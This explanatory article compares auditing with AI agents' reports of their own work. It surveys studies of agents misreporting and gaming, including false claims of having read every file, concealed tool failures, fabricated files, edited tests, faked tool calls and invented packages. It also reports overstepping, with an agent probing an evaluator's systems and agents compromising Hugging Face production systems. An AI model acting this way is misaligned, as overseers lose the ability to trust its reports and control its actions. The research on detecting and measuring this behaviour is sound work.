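Inspectors looked at 63 or 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop from 20 percent to 8. Either the audits improved or the inspections changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been 17 percent if it had kept falling at its earlier pace, and questions whether audits improved so much in a year. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that most of the PCAOB's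 board was new and that its inspection program had changed too. Audit firms have argued that the earlier rise partly reflected inspectors counting minor errors, CAalley reported. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make the rate a doubtful measure of audit quality over time.

Enforcement has also dropped. The SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions in 2025, down from 31 in 2024, according to CFO Dive (2026). Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* calculated that this was one-fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Settlements fell from $907 million to $31 million. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure*, which counts cases differently and by fiscal year, found 19 before the change of administration and seven after it, but cautions that enforcement often slows when an agency's leadership changes. However,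 the 2025 total was also well below those in the first years of the previous two SEC chairs, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. None of these counts measures how much fraud there was.

Tips expose far more fraud than external audits do, at least among the cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). In an older edition, external audits found only 3 percent of the frauds, less than half the share discovered by accident, according to The American Genius' *Financial fraud is costly, but do audits solve the problem?*

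The comparison probably makes auditors look worse than they are. The sample includes only frauds that someone discovered and a certified examiner investigated, and most of them are thefts from an employer. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*, only 5 percent of cases involved false financial statements. The median loss in the 2026 study was $104,000, which at a large company would usually be too small to affect the auditor's opinion.

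## How often agents' reports are false

Investigators took months or longer to reconstruct what Enron and Lehman had done. An AI agent's work is easier to reconstruct, because the transcript records every tool call and researchers can rerun the same task as often as they like. Since late 2025, several groups have used transcripts and repeated runs to count false reports. The rates they found range from about 6 percent to more than 90 percent, largely because they counted different things under different conditions.

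### Claiming to have read every file

The file-review test that Smyth and colleagues used to study overclaims is called OverclaimBench. All the tools work and all the files are there, so the agent could finish every task. There are five:

- turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next round of work
- vet a collection of mathematical proofs
- audit the security of a billing service
- review the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure
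- decide whether a payments service is ready for release

Each set of files fits within every model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The prompts are neutral and ask the agent to say how it scoped its review.

The researchers tested 12 models. Eight proprietary ones ran in their makers' command-line software, and four open-weight ones ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That left 1,140 runs.

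To measure coverage, the researchers counted a file as read if a tool returned to the agent at least one line that appears in no other file. They then used a language model to compare the agent's report with the list of unread files and classify whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
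|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Left a file unread and admitted a gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left a file unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left a file unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading, either by omission or by explicit overclaiming.

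The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. The ranking of the models depends heavily on whether omissions count as misleading. All 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports explicitly claimed a complete review. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only eight of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 54. More capable models weren't reliably more honest. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model, but 40 of its other 53 reports were misleading.

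The definition of "read" is very lenient. An agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file, and the researchers don't count it as an overclaim if the agent says it read that file in full. Only 19.3 percent of runs covered every distinctive line. Even among the runs in which the agent saw at least part of every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of those lines. With a stricter definition, the researchers would have found more incomplete reviews and probably more overclaims.

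The choice of tasks, by contrast, pushes the measured rates up. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so the researchers used larger sets and scattered the important evidence across the files. Real code often looks like that, but many everyday tasks are shorter. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general.

Coding agents can also delegate to subagents, separate agents that do part of the work and report back. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required delegation in half the runs and prohibited it in the rest. Delegation made coverage more complete. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. The Claude models left gaps undisclosed more often with subagents than without them. The GPT models did so in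 all or nearly all cases either way.

The main agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic, in the system card describing its testing of Opus 5, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each set of files so they could test whether false claims of completeness hid anything important. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. The extra misses came from unread lines rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time if they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8 percent of the time if they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that someone still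 had to check the rest.

### Reports from real coding work

OverclaimBench tests agents on work that researchers deliberately made demanding. The best evidence on ordinary work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026). They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. After removing reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, they had 435.

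One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported. A lack of testing alone did not make a claim unfaithful. For example, an agent could truthfully report a code change it had never tested.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24 percent. Of those 162, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way.

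To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a developer had challenged the agent's report and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. They also checked the records, since an agent may apologize for something it got right.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
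| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending items when the directory lists ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belongs to an older version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims fit more than one category.

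Most of these agents had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached the pull request, the proposal the developer wanted to use to deliver them. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. Wrong technical explanations are harder to spot, so a collection of challenged claims probably contains too few of them. The share of all unfaithful claims that overstate success may therefore differ from 69.3 percent.

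After a developer challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 developer turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The times exclude developers' reading and thinking between messages. They include work the agent should already have finished, so a more accurate report would not have saved all of that time. About 40 percent of developers' messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 percent in other sessions.

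Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It picks out the claims in a report, compares them with the transcript up to that point and gives evidence for each verdict. Its instructions draw on the four categories in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims that they had been able to label, all from reports in the random sample.

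| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The improvement of 12.64 points is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). Most of it comes from recall. When given only a general request, the model missed two in five unfaithful claims.

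The comparison may make FaithDetector look more accurate than it is, because the team that wrote its instructions also decided which claims were unfaithful. Even so, FaithDetector and the team sometimes disagreed about how much evidence a claim needs. In one report, an agent said that an installation command had generated a file. The team accepted this because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

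### Why the two rates can't be compared

OverclaimBench's 80.4 percent covers only runs in which the agent had a gap to admit, so comparing it with the 37.24 percent from real work does not show that agents are about twice as misleading in the laboratory. Of all OverclaimBench runs, 54.6 percent produced misleading reports and 35.9 percent produced explicit overclaims.

That last number is close to the rate Yang and colleagues found, but only by coincidence. OverclaimBench checks only whether the report is honest about which files the agent read, and it counts silence against the agent. Yang and colleagues checked all kinds of claims about the work, but faulted a report only for claims it actually made. If an agent reads every file but reports the wrong number of bugs, OverclaimBench would find nothing wrong, while Yang and colleagues would label the report unfaithful. If the agent instead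 skips ten files and says nothing about coverage, its report could fail OverclaimBench but pass Yang and colleagues' check. Neither study counted false successes, which Advani measured on two existing benchmarks.

### What users notice

Yang and colleagues started from an earlier study to find their admitted cases. For that study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for problems that a developer had objected to, and identified 16,118 episodes. Inaccurate self-reporting, such as a premature claim of success, appeared in 22.58 percent of them, or about 3,640. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misunderstanding the request were more common.

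The 22.58 percent is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. If a developer believes a false report, or fixes the problem without mentioning it, the log contains no complaint and the study doesn't count it. The true number of false reports must therefore be higher, but the study gives no way to estimate by how much.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But developers objected less often overall during that time, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line, the share rose in both groups, but neither increase was statistically significant.

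Across all kinds of problems, developers lost only effort and trust in 90.50 percent of episodes. When the log showed how a problem ended, the agent had usually fixed it after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in only 3 percent of these cases, partly because the data would not include problems that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Still, most of the visible corrections depended on a person paying attention.

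Complaints on Reddit are an even weaker guide to frequency. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts and extracted 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work badly. In 10.3 percent of these descriptions, the agent reported actions it never took, the fourth most common of 23 categories. In one post, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had not updated one of them.

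The researchers did not intend the Reddit data as an estimate of how common the failures are. When they asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the answers barely correlated with how often the same failures appeared on Reddit. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice. If false reports follow that pattern, counts based on complaints will miss many of the most serious ones.

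### When a tool fails

In several studies, researchers deliberately stop the agent from finishing its task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools or missing information. Its idea of "upward deception" comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their bosses.

| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Range across models |
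|---|---|---|---|
| No tool could open the file | The agent didn't report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | The agent didn't report the problem | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | The agent used the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | The agent didn't report the failure | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
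| The file to download did not exist | The agent didn't report the failure | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last two situations, some agents wrote a file themselves and presented it as the download. This happened in 22 percent of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45 percent when the file did not exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but usually labeled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

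Part of the problem came from the instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to say that the file wouldn't open. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the rates fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. When they told the same models not to guess and to report anything unusual, concealment fell from 64 to 25 percent for one model, from 83 to 50 percent for another and from 78 to 30 percent for the third. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

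Newer research suggests that how honestly agents report a tool failure depends heavily on how clearly the tool signals it. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response explicitly marked the call as failed, they reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

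*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents noticed about 91 percent of faults that came with an error message, but missed 41 percent of those that didn't. In some of the missed cases, the agent's report glossed over the inconsistency. Models trained to reason at length were no better at noticing faults than simpler models from the same family, and in two of three families they were significantly worse.

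These findings are hard to reconcile with the older results, because the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' tests also returned error messages. Models may have improved since then, or the fixed answer formats may have mattered more than the messages. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents treated a line of text such as "file not found" as a minor problem and carried on.

An agent can also report that a task is complete because someone else is supposed to finish it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, asked agents to report their progress at fixed points in scripted tasks. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 percent to 64.4 percent, although the same work remained unfinished.

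The test covered nine deployments, each a model with the settings under which it runs. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Some agents may have understood "completed" to mean that their own part was over. That would be sensible between colleagues, but it is risky when software uses the word to decide whether to stop. In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent signaled that it was done and the program stopped, although the customer's internet speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200.

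### Longer deployments and the companies' own figures

Tests with scripted tasks can miss what happens when agents run for days and deal with several people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. In several of the 11 case studies, agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed it was not. In one case, an agent said it had deleted confidential information, but the underlying data was still accessible. In another case, an agent disabled its entire email client because it had no tool for deleting emails, and did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone.

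The study shows that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it can't show how often they do, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and the researchers chose which cases to describe.

AI companies have much more data, but they publish little of it in a form that others can compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. The card's summary, dated September 1, gives no percentage, and the rate could still be high even if it improves on Fable 5's, given how often Fable 5 misled users in OverclaimBench. The card also describes the new model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when the harm seems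 low.

OpenAI's published figure is for serious misaligned behavior, which covers much more than false claims of completion. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for such behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. False claims of completion may have fallen by more or less than half. OpenAI also found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol, meaning that its misbehavior is harder to detect by watching it work, which may make the drop in flags less reassuring.

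An auditor would rank these figures among the weakest kinds of evidence, with other statements by management. Nobody outside the companies can easily repeat the measurements. The figures may well be accurate, but a user can't work out from them how likely a given report is to be false.

### Mistakes or lies

These numbers could all describe mistakes, since none of the studies measured what an agent knew or meant. Shapira and colleagues state that they make no claims about agents' inner states. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but they define it as a final report that makes the work look more successful than the recorded actions show, and they argue that it can arise without any aim to deceive.

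A transcript can show whether the correct information was available to the agent. In one run that Guo and colleagues describe, an agent searched for the dose of a drug and its log showed "Dose found: None". The agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. It had the information that its search had failed, because the result was in the text it was working from. But the model may not have taken the result into account when it wrote the report. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents often overlook a fault that has no error message.

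The results of *Fabrication After Tool Failure* fit quite well with the idea that false reports are mistakes, since agents reported a failure honestly once the system notified them of it. The effect of adding one sentence to the prompt is more ambiguous, because the sentence might have helped agents recognize a failure or might have led them to think that admitting one was acceptable.

The false reports in OverclaimBench are harder to explain this way. No tool had failed, and an agent that had done the work itself had a record in its context of which files it had opened. An agent could still lose track of what it had read during a long run, and the researchers could not distinguish such a mistake from a deliberate false claim.

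Random mistakes should understate an agent's progress about as often as they overstate it. On τ²-bench, Wang and colleagues found many reports that understated progress. Among the five deployments that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong but readable reports named a stage the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported its stage throughout the middle of its tasks, once the researchers allowed for a formatting problem. After completion it was right only 48.1 percent of the time, and its wrong answers described the work as less finished than it was.

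These agents were clearly not trying to make their progress look as good as possible. The claims that Yang and colleagues collected mostly overstate progress, but developers have little reason to challenge a report that understates it. Even a real tendency to overstate progress wouldn't prove intent, because training that rewards successful-looking reports could produce it without any plan to mislead.

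Faked records are stronger evidence of deliberate behavior than a wrong sentence in a report. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into an incident where agents tried to game a hacking test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. But this was one unusual incident, and it doesn't show that the everyday overclaims have the same cause.

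The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. If agents mostly overlook failures, clearer error messages should prevent many false reports. Those messages would not have helped in OverclaimBench, where there was no error to display and the agents only had to report which files they had not read.

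## How agents pass a check without doing the task

Checking the end state instead of the agent's final report would expose many false claims. But a program can check only what it can measure, which is usually a substitute for what the user wants. For example, when a developer wants a bug fixed, the checker runs a set of tests. If the agent gets the tests to pass without fixing the bug, the result is a gamed pass.

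### What evaluators have caught

Hamin and Edelman used a language model to search CAISI's old evaluation transcripts for cheating, and people then confirmed each successful case. Some agents had gamed the grader. Others had found information that gave away the answer. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination.

| Test | The task | What some agents did | Share of runs that passed this way |
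|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system and find a secret string | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Looked up a later version that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug in open-source software | Disabled a check or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Use a particular security flaw to produce an effect on a server | Produced the effect by overloading the server | 4.8% |

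These rates are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. They also combine models that behaved differently. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks each. All five solutions that only fit the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so that model's own rate was 1 percent. Failed attempts to pass a check without doing the task were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string in a Cybench task, and none guessed correctly.

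Looking up an answer does more harm to an evaluation than to a user. If an agent copies a bug fix from a newer version of the software, a developer may be glad to have it, but an evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent can fix a bug that nobody has solved yet. NIST therefore judges these cases by the evaluator's intent.

Models sometimes seem to recognize that they are cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The program it wrote copied the correct answer from the scoring system and interfered with the timer, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently maintained that its shortcut was what the user wanted.

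The rate also depended heavily on the task. METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. One possible reason is that the research tasks let the model read the entire scoring program. On one task, asking o3 to use only the methods that the designer probably intended didn't help much. It planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent with that request, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

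The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

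Cheating can make a measurement of ability nearly useless. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

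It is unclear how much less newer models cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on coding tasks and concluded that Anthropic had resolved the cheating users reported in earlier Claude models. But *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a cheating rate of 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of seven models. The newer model may be better, or the coding tasks may have offered fewer opportunities to cheat. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that such opportunities matter a great deal. No agent cheated on the tasks based on a mathematics competition, while most runs on another benchmark showed signs of cheating.

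### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

All these counts depend on someone deciding whether a suspicious solution was a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass.

They took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Zhong and colleagues created two versions of each task:

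- In the one-off version, they changed a single expected answer.
- In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicts an existing one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave 20,111 agents problems in which a visible test contradicted the instructions. The main prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found such a contradiction. The system labeled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, which an agent could do only by cheating, so the pass rate was also the cheating rate.

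Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the changes to the tests. For the larger tasks, they confirmed that the new tests rejected both the known correct solution and the original, unrepaired code. They ended up with 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that returned special answers for the test cases.

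On the small conflicting problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strictest. On the larger tasks, a stricter prompt reduced its cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting GPT-5 flag the task for a person and stop working lowered the rate to 9 percent, though the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks.

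The impossible tasks are also useful for testing LLM judges, because an agent can pass them only by cheating. Two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the small problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger tasks. In one case, a judge accepted an agent's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older software. CAISI also relied on language models to find suspicious runs, so its lower bounds could be well below the true rates.

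Some of the impossible tasks have faults that Zhong and colleagues did not intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their test files were broken, some so badly that they would not compile. An agent might appear to be cheating if it repaired such a file but would fail if it didn't, so it is hard to tell whether the faults raise or lower the measured cheating rates. The rates also don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

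Impossible tasks do occur by accident, however. AISI once made a hacking test unsolvable by misconfiguring it. The model tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

### Inventing missing software

Missing software is a more common obstacle than a contradictory test. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that install the software a project needs and then run its tests. The usual checks on this work can be weak even when agents don't cheat. Matter cites a study in which 90 percent of projects passed an automatic scan for missing components, but only 38 percent passed when a program tried to load the components.

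Matter built projects that required a package the agents could not legitimately get, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a substitute for the package or altered the tests. A control project had everything it needed. The table shows how often two models got the tests to pass in the impossible projects, with 16 runs per condition. Both models ran in a simple agent that Matter wrote for the experiment.

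| Measures against cheating | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy, the tool and a specific rule against substitutes | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench | 3 | 0 |
| The strict prompt and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

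The agents set up the control project in every run, so the measures didn't stop them from doing work that was possible. A reporting tool had no effect by itself, because neither model used it. The agents needed a rule that named the specific behavior, and Qwen also seemed to need a clear way to stop. Under the strict prompt alone, Qwen's other 13 runs continued until they reached the step limit.

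Rules were less effective in SetupX, an existing installation system. Agents created a substitute in all 16 runs without a rule and in 15 of the 24 runs where the prompt explicitly prohibited it. One agent recalled the rule and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter later added the strict prompt and the reporting tool to SetupX and to a similar system, Repo2Run. In SetupX, cheating stopped once agents could report a problem the same way they called any other tool. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed after that change. The number fell to zero only when Matter also replaced the system's original prompt and removed a reminder, repeated at every step, to get the tests to pass.

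The runs without any rule are weaker evidence of misconduct than they look. Programmers often write stand-ins for missing software so that they can test everything else, and the prompt asked the agents to make the tests pass. Matter also counted every passing run as a cheat, even if the agent openly described its substitute in its final explanation and the user would therefore know what had happened. The agents that broke an explicit rule are harder to excuse. The main experiment covered only two models and two impossible projects, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

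The consequences can extend beyond a bad installation. In an incident that Matter cites, agents given impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

In a corrupt success, the agent does the task but breaks required procedure. Cao and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens on τ-bench. They gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the expected result and the full transcript of each run, and had it answer six yes-or-no questions about the agent's conduct and statements. GPT-5 also had to identify the turn where each violation occurred.

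They tested three models in the benchmark's retail and airline settings, with four attempts at each task.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: success rate on the benchmark | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: success rate without violations | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| **Retail: share of successes with a violation** | **27%** | **56%** | **76%** |
| Airline: success rate on the benchmark | 60% | 48% | 40% |
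| Airline: success rate without violations | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| **Airline: share of successes with a violation** | **27%** | **38%** | **78%** |

The benchmark ranks Mistral above Kimi in the retail setting, but Kimi comes out ahead once violations count.

In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her account, which showed a regular membership, but transferred her to a human colleague and described her in the summary as a Gold member. The run scored full marks because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

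Because a language model made these judgments, Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs it had flagged. They confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. Removing the mistaken flags would lower the airline figures only slightly, to about 25 percent for GPT-5 and 74 percent for Mistral. In a random sample of 150 other assessments, they confirmed 89 percent.

The airline review covered only flagged runs, so it could find false alarms but not violations the judge had missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own work, and it got the best result. The review would not have shown whether GPT-5 was lenient with itself.

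The broad definition of a violation raises the share of corrupt successes much more than the judge's false alarms do. The agent broke the airline's policy in 13 of GPT-5's 32 flagged runs, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. Most of the other runs involved incorrect statements to the customer. If only policy breaches count, the share of corrupt successes falls to roughly 11 percent for GPT-5, 15 percent for Kimi and 29 percent for Mistral. These numbers are approximate. They include some breaches that were only improper offers, and they leave out a run in which the agent charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69, because Cao and colleagues classified it as ignoring the customer's wishes.

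*Willful Disobedience* found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 83 percent. This appears to support the higher figures, but such a percentage depends mostly on which rules the evaluator counts. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules prohibited. It appeared in 128 of the model's 140 runs, successful or not, and a customer might never notice it.

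### Can a test include the procedure?

Cao and colleagues argue that grading only the outcome ignores how the agent reached it, so a reckless agent can score as well as a careful one. This is a serious problem if the recklessness would eventually cause harm. For example, an agent that skips identity checks will get the right result as long as every caller is honest, but it will eventually give a refund to someone posing as a customer.

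An evaluator can make the procedure part of the definition of success. CAISI did this after agents crashed servers without using the intended security flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new rule, under which an agent fails if it produces the right effect by another method.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents acting on behalf of patients follow the rules as well as achieve the required outcomes. Agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but followed all the rules in only 667 of those 921. In the other 254, or 28 percent, the agent had typically acted before it had the necessary evidence or without the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases but broke a rule in 36 percent of them. Violations rose from 11 percent of completed runs in the easiest cases to 45 percent in the hardest.

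The reply works well for rules that somebody has thought of and written down properly. CAISI found that one of its old rules was too broad because it barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers would routinely download the source code. Cao and colleagues concede that their method can't cover unwritten professional norms and treats a trivial violation as seriously as a dangerous one. Evaluators who include procedural rules in a test therefore have to decide which ones matter enough to fail an agent that otherwise did the job.

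The evaluator also needs evidence that the agent followed those rules. A database can show that a refund went out without showing that the customer agreed to it. CAISI suggests reviewing transcripts or adding an LLM judge, which brings back the errors that Zhong and colleagues measured. A company can avoid some of those errors if its identity-check system records every check and a program looks for the record, as long as the agent can't write the record itself.

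## Grading an agent by the end state it leaves

A record that the agent can't write is also the basis of an end-state check, which has five steps:

1. Load the same starting records before every run, so that any later difference comes from that run.
2. Define the changes the task requires and the changes it forbids.
3. Run the agent, and let it change the records only through the tools that the test provides.
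4. Once the agent has stopped, read the records by a route that the agent can't write to.
5. Compare them with the definition from step 2. The run passes only if every required change is there and no forbidden one is.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test system that grades an agent by the end state it leaves. In its example, a traveler asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. The booking starts with no special requests, and the support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket solved with the right resolution. A language model plays the traveler and gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. The test program then collects the records through separate tools that the agent never sees. If the agent says it has added the request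 but the field is still empty, the run fails.

One requirement in this example has no database field. The agent must tell the traveler that the quiet room depends on availability, and it could phrase this in many ways. ThinkingBox therefore uses an LLM judge to check only this requirement, and the program checks the rest.

A carelessly prepared starting state can make an agent look better or worse than it is. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier attempts. Leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

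### Why the agent can't check itself

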